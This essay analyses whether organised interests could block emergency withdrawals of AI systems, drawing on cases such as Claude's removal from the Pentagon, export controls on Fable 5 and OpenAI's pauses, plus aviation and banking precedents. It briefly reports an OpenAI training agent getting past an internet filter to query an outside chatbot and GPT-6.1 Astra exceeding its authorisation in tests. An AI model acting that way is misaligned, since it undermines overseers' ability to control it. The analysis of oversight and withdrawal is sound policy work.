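Claude was hard to replace. It was then the only AI model on the military's classified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. It was also built into Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir for analysing intelligence and finding targets. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. The day after Trump's order, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Pentagon staff kept using Claude during the war.

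Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some users were deliberately slow to stop using Claude, while others expected the dispute to end and were preparing to go back to it. In some offices, staff who complied did Claude's work by hand in Excel. One official explained that "no one wants to end their career over this". Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

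The whole removal took about seven months. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90% of the work had moved to other models and Maven had moved months earlier, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). In early October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But the BBC's sources said staff had been using Claude for intelligence work and operations against Iran as recently as the week before, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The sources also described Claude as part of Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account.

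The Air Force's research laboratory told contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, before the Pentagon's deadline, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). Michael came to see the Pentagon's reliance on one model as a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

The government had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company challenged the Pentagon in two courts. A judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government needed only one of the two designations to keep Claude out.

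On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, and it says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. By then the Pentagon said it had already stopped using Claude.

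The six-month deadline makes this a poor test of an emergency, but much better evidence of dependence. The president gave a direct order to an organisation built on obeying orders, and its staff still missed the deadline by about a month. Anthropic might not have been able to stop them using the model either. The government dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the military's version of Claude after installation, which suggests that Anthropic couldn't have switched it off remotely.

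### Developers that stopped themselves

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

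On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then promised a broad pause in work that let its most capable models use software tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In tests, the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

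These decisions delayed the companies and probably lost them money, so developers do sometimes act against their commercial interests without an order. But OpenAI's customers had never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so they had no reason to petition to keep it. The model OpenAI had begun selling on 3 September was GPT-6 Astra. The companies also decided for themselves what to stop and when to start again.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon | GPT-6.1 Astra |
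|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for stopping | Fear that hackers would misuse it | A contract dispute | It exceeded its authority in tests |
| How new | On sale for three days | In government use since 2024 | Not yet released |
| Substitutes | Several, available at once | None at first on classified systems | GPT-6 Astra |
| How embedded | Barely | Deeply, especially in Maven | Not at all outside OpenAI |
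| Result | Off within hours, back after 19 days | Removed after about seven months | Release shelved |

In these three cases, the more people had built around a system, the longer it took to stop. With so few cases this could be coincidence, especially since officials gave the Pentagon more time. None of the cases had the combination people worry about, which is deep dependence on a system and a withdrawal order that takes effect the same day.

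### Who can order a withdrawal, and how fast?

| Source of the power | Who uses it | Likely speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the model | The developer | Minutes | Copies on other organisations' machines |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Same day | Aimed at foreign users |
| US supply-chain laws | Pentagon and other agencies | Months, in Claude's case | Government work only |
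| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president | Days or less | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Weeks, or less if urgent | The EU market only |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers | Days or less | Lapses within about a week unless Parliament approves |

Export controls worked as an off switch in June almost by accident. The order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't identify them, so Americans lost access to the models too. A developer that could check nationality would be free to keep its model running across the United States. Cutting off only foreign nationals might be acceptable if the danger were foreign hackers, but it would do little about a misaligned system.

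The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department had told companies as early as 2009 that using software remotely doesn't count as exporting it, and Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. American law exempts export-control decisions from most ordinary court review, so challengers have to make harder arguments, such as claiming that the department exceeded its powers. Legion argued this, but the government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

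The European Union has the clearest power to order a withdrawal. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose (foundation) models. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases.

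A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. A company that expected to earn more than this from the model in Europe could make more money by refusing and paying the fine. But refusing would put its reputation and its future dealings with regulators at serious risk, so most companies would probably comply.

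The American emergency powers act and the British contingencies law are broad, but neither was written with AI in mind, and courts might not accept their use against a domestic developer. Courts can also act quickly, as in 2010, when a judge blocked the halt to deepwater drilling within four weeks. But judges often defer to governments on national security, as the majority did in Anthropic's case in Washington.

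### The sky in 2001 and the banks in 1933

On the morning of 11 September 2001, hijackers crashed airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. The Federal Aviation Administration ordered all of the roughly 4,500 civilian aircraft over the United States to land, and nearly all were on the ground within three hours. Airlines lost almost all their domestic business that day, but none tried to stop the order, because they didn't want to lose more planes and everyone could see the danger on television.

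The lobbying came afterwards. Airlines resumed passenger flights on 13 September, and nine days later President Bush signed a law giving them $5 billion and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. Reagan National Airport, which is close to the Pentagon, stayed shut until 4 October while local politicians and businesses pressed for it to reopen. Owners of private planes had less influence and couldn't use the airport again until 2005.

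President Roosevelt's closure of the banks in March 1933 followed a similar course. He relied on a wartime trading law of 1917 that may not have allowed it, and Congress approved the closure three days later. Few bankers objected, because runs were destroying their banks anyway, but they argued about who could reopen. The head of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco thought Bank of America was too weak to reopen. Its chairman, A. P. Giannini, appealed to Washington with the help of powerful friends, including the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst. The Treasury Secretary overruled the San Francisco Fed's head, and Bank of America reopened with the first group on 13 March. It survived, so Giannini's lobbying may have corrected a mistake.

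In both years the people with most to lose accepted the stoppage and then fought over how it would end. They had little choice at first, because events moved too fast for them to organise. They could also see the danger, and it threatened them directly. A warning that an AI model is misaligned might rest on test results that few people understand, while the model keeps answering questions as usual. Its users might therefore ask for it back on the first day.

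### Blocking, delaying, narrowing and reversing an order

Opponents who can't block an order may still delay it, narrow it to fewer users or get it reversed. Nobody blocked an order in the 2026 cases, but a successful block would be hard to see, because an official who drops a plan after a call from a developer has no reason to announce it. The public cases therefore probably make officials look more successful at withdrawing systems than they are.

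Efforts to delay withdrawal succeeded at the Pentagon, mostly because the system was hard to replace. That was a contract dispute, so a month's delay did little harm. If a model might cause a disaster within a week, a month's delay would be as bad as blocking the order.

Officials narrowed the June order when they let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again before anyone else. This was reasonable if the danger was misuse, because those organisations were unlikely to attack anybody. It would have been a mistake with a model that might act against its operators, since such a model could do the most damage in hospitals and power companies.

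Restoring a withdrawn model is safest when it depends on fixing the fault, as it largely did with Fable 5. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours in 2025 because customers complained. That did little damage when the withdrawal was a product change customers disliked, but a developer that expects complaints to force a model's return will be slower to withdraw one. A long withdrawal gives opponents time to find new allies, and the official who ordered it may leave office.

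### A model of when interests matter

Suppose that withdrawing a system costs 10 and that a disaster would cost 500. Withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above

10 ÷ 500 = 2%.

Now suppose that the cost of withdrawal falls on organised groups, and that their lobbying leads officials to count it three times over. Officials then order a withdrawal only if the chance of disaster is above

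(3 × 10) ÷ 500 = 6%.

The system should stay on if the chance is below 2%, and officials withdraw it despite the lobbying if the chance is above 6%. Interests therefore change the result only when the chance is between 2% and 6%. At 5%, for example, the public loses 25 on average if the system stays on and 10 if officials withdraw it, so it loses an extra 15 when lobbying keeps the system on.

That range can grow quickly. Suppose the danger is spread evenly over ten weeks, and consultations and lawsuits use up the first five. An order can then prevent only half the expected harm, so the chance of disaster must be twice as high before officials act. Doubt has the same effect if officials have learned to halve the probability in every warning they hear. Withdrawal itself also does more harm when more people depend on the system.

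| Situation | Prompt withdrawal is worthwhile above | Officials order it above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 6% |
| An order takes effect after half the danger has passed | 2% | 12% |
| Officials believe half of each warning | 2% | 12% |
| Wider dependence raises the cost from 10 to 25 | 5% | 15% |
| All three together | 5% | 60% |

In the last row, officials would leave the system on even if a disaster were more likely than not. Wider dependence also raises the probability of disaster at which withdrawal becomes worthwhile, because withdrawal would hurt more people. The other changes don't have this justification.

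All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much extra weight organised losers get. That weight may have been very low in June 2026, when the government was already in court with Anthropic. Real officials also wouldn't have a single estimate of the danger. They might hear 0.1% from the developer and 20% from its critics, and lobbying could work by persuading them which estimate to believe.

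### The cost of false alarms

Under a rule that prevents disasters, officials will also withdraw many safe systems. Suppose a withdrawal costs 10, a disaster costs 500, and officials receive 100 separate warnings, each with a 5% chance of being right. Withdrawing the system every time costs 1,000 and prevents five disasters on average, which would have cost 2,500. This is a good policy, even though about 95 of the 100 withdrawals would be unnecessary. If the warnings were right only 1% of the time, the withdrawals would still cost 1,000 but would prevent an average loss of only 500.

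False alarms also make people stop believing warnings, so the next official has to overcome more doubt before ordering a withdrawal. If the June order was a false alarm, it probably made a second order harder to justify to the security specialists who opposed the first, and governments need people like them to confirm a real danger.

Opposition from the losers can also correct officials who exaggerate the risk. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 1.5% and officials think it is 4.5%. Without opposition, they would withdraw a system that should stay on. With the threefold weight, they would withdraw it only if they thought the chance was at least 6%, so they leave it running. Officials may also have other motives for an order, as Anthropic alleged in the Pentagon dispute, and then it helps if someone has the money and the will to sue. A law that silenced the losers would also remove this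 protection.

Short halts need less proof, so officials can stop a dangerous model sooner, and they do less harm if the model turns out to be safe. They work best when the people who lose from a halt trust officials to restore a safe model promptly.

### The argument, one premise at a time

The claim that interests would block an emergency withdrawal rests on five premises:

1. People will already depend on a dangerous system when the evidence against it appears.
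2. Some groups will lose a great deal if it stops, because they have no good substitute.
3. Those groups will oppose the withdrawal, although the danger threatens them too.
4. They will be able to influence the decision in time.
5. Whoever decides will give way, and the system will stay on long enough to do serious harm.

The argument's five premises are correlated, because wide reliance on an AI system makes each of them more likely. If they were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, all five would hold only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Because they are correlated, the argument could be unconvincing for most systems and quite strong for a few.

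Evidence of danger sometimes arrives early. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within three days of Fable 5's release, and OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's fault before any customer had used it. Testing is less likely to catch a misaligned model that behaves well until it has something to gain by behaving badly, so the first premise is more plausible for this kind of danger, which matters most here. The premise also becomes more plausible as developers release models more widely and customers adopt them faster.

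How much customers lose when a model is withdrawn depends on whether they have a substitute. Customers who lost Fable 5 could use Opus 4.8 the same day, and Italian programmers had several alternatives when ChatGPT became unavailable in 2023. The Pentagon's experience shows that replacing an embedded model can take months even when good alternatives exist. If a whole class of models is withdrawn, there may be no alternative, and the second premise then looks close to certain.

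The groups that would lose from a withdrawal don't always oppose it. Amazon supplied the evidence against its own investment, and the airlines of 2001 accepted an order that grounded their planes. It is hard to find anyone in these cases who believed the danger was grave and still wanted to keep going. In June, people instead denied that the danger was grave. The third premise is therefore weak when everyone can see the threat, but much stronger when experts disagree, because people can then sincerely believe the experts who tell them what they would like to hear.

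Most opponents are too slow to stop a same-day order. In June the open letter took two days and the first customer's lawsuit took 11, and both came after the models had gone offline. The developer is an important exception, because it usually controls the switch and officials will probably consult it before they act. Anthropic obeyed an order it thought was wrong, but it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reasons to avoid a fight with the government. If a developer refused, officials would have to threaten fines, go to court or cut the power to data centres, and each would give other opponents time to join in. Investors could also reach a president quickly, judging by how soon Trump intervened when Nvidia's shares fell.

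Whether officials would give way is the hardest premise to judge. The FAA kept the 737 MAX flying after the first crash despite its own estimate of the risk, and the pressure on it was fairly subtle. By contrast, the Trump administration kept its controls on Fable 5 for about two weeks after more than 100 specialists asked it to lift them, and it insisted on removing Claude from the military during a war. But Anthropic was an easy target, because the administration had been fighting the company for months and Anthropic had paid for much of the election campaign for stricter AI rules. Nobody has shown that this affected the June order. Still, officials might not have acted as fast against a developer they liked, with a model that hospitals and government offices had used for two years.
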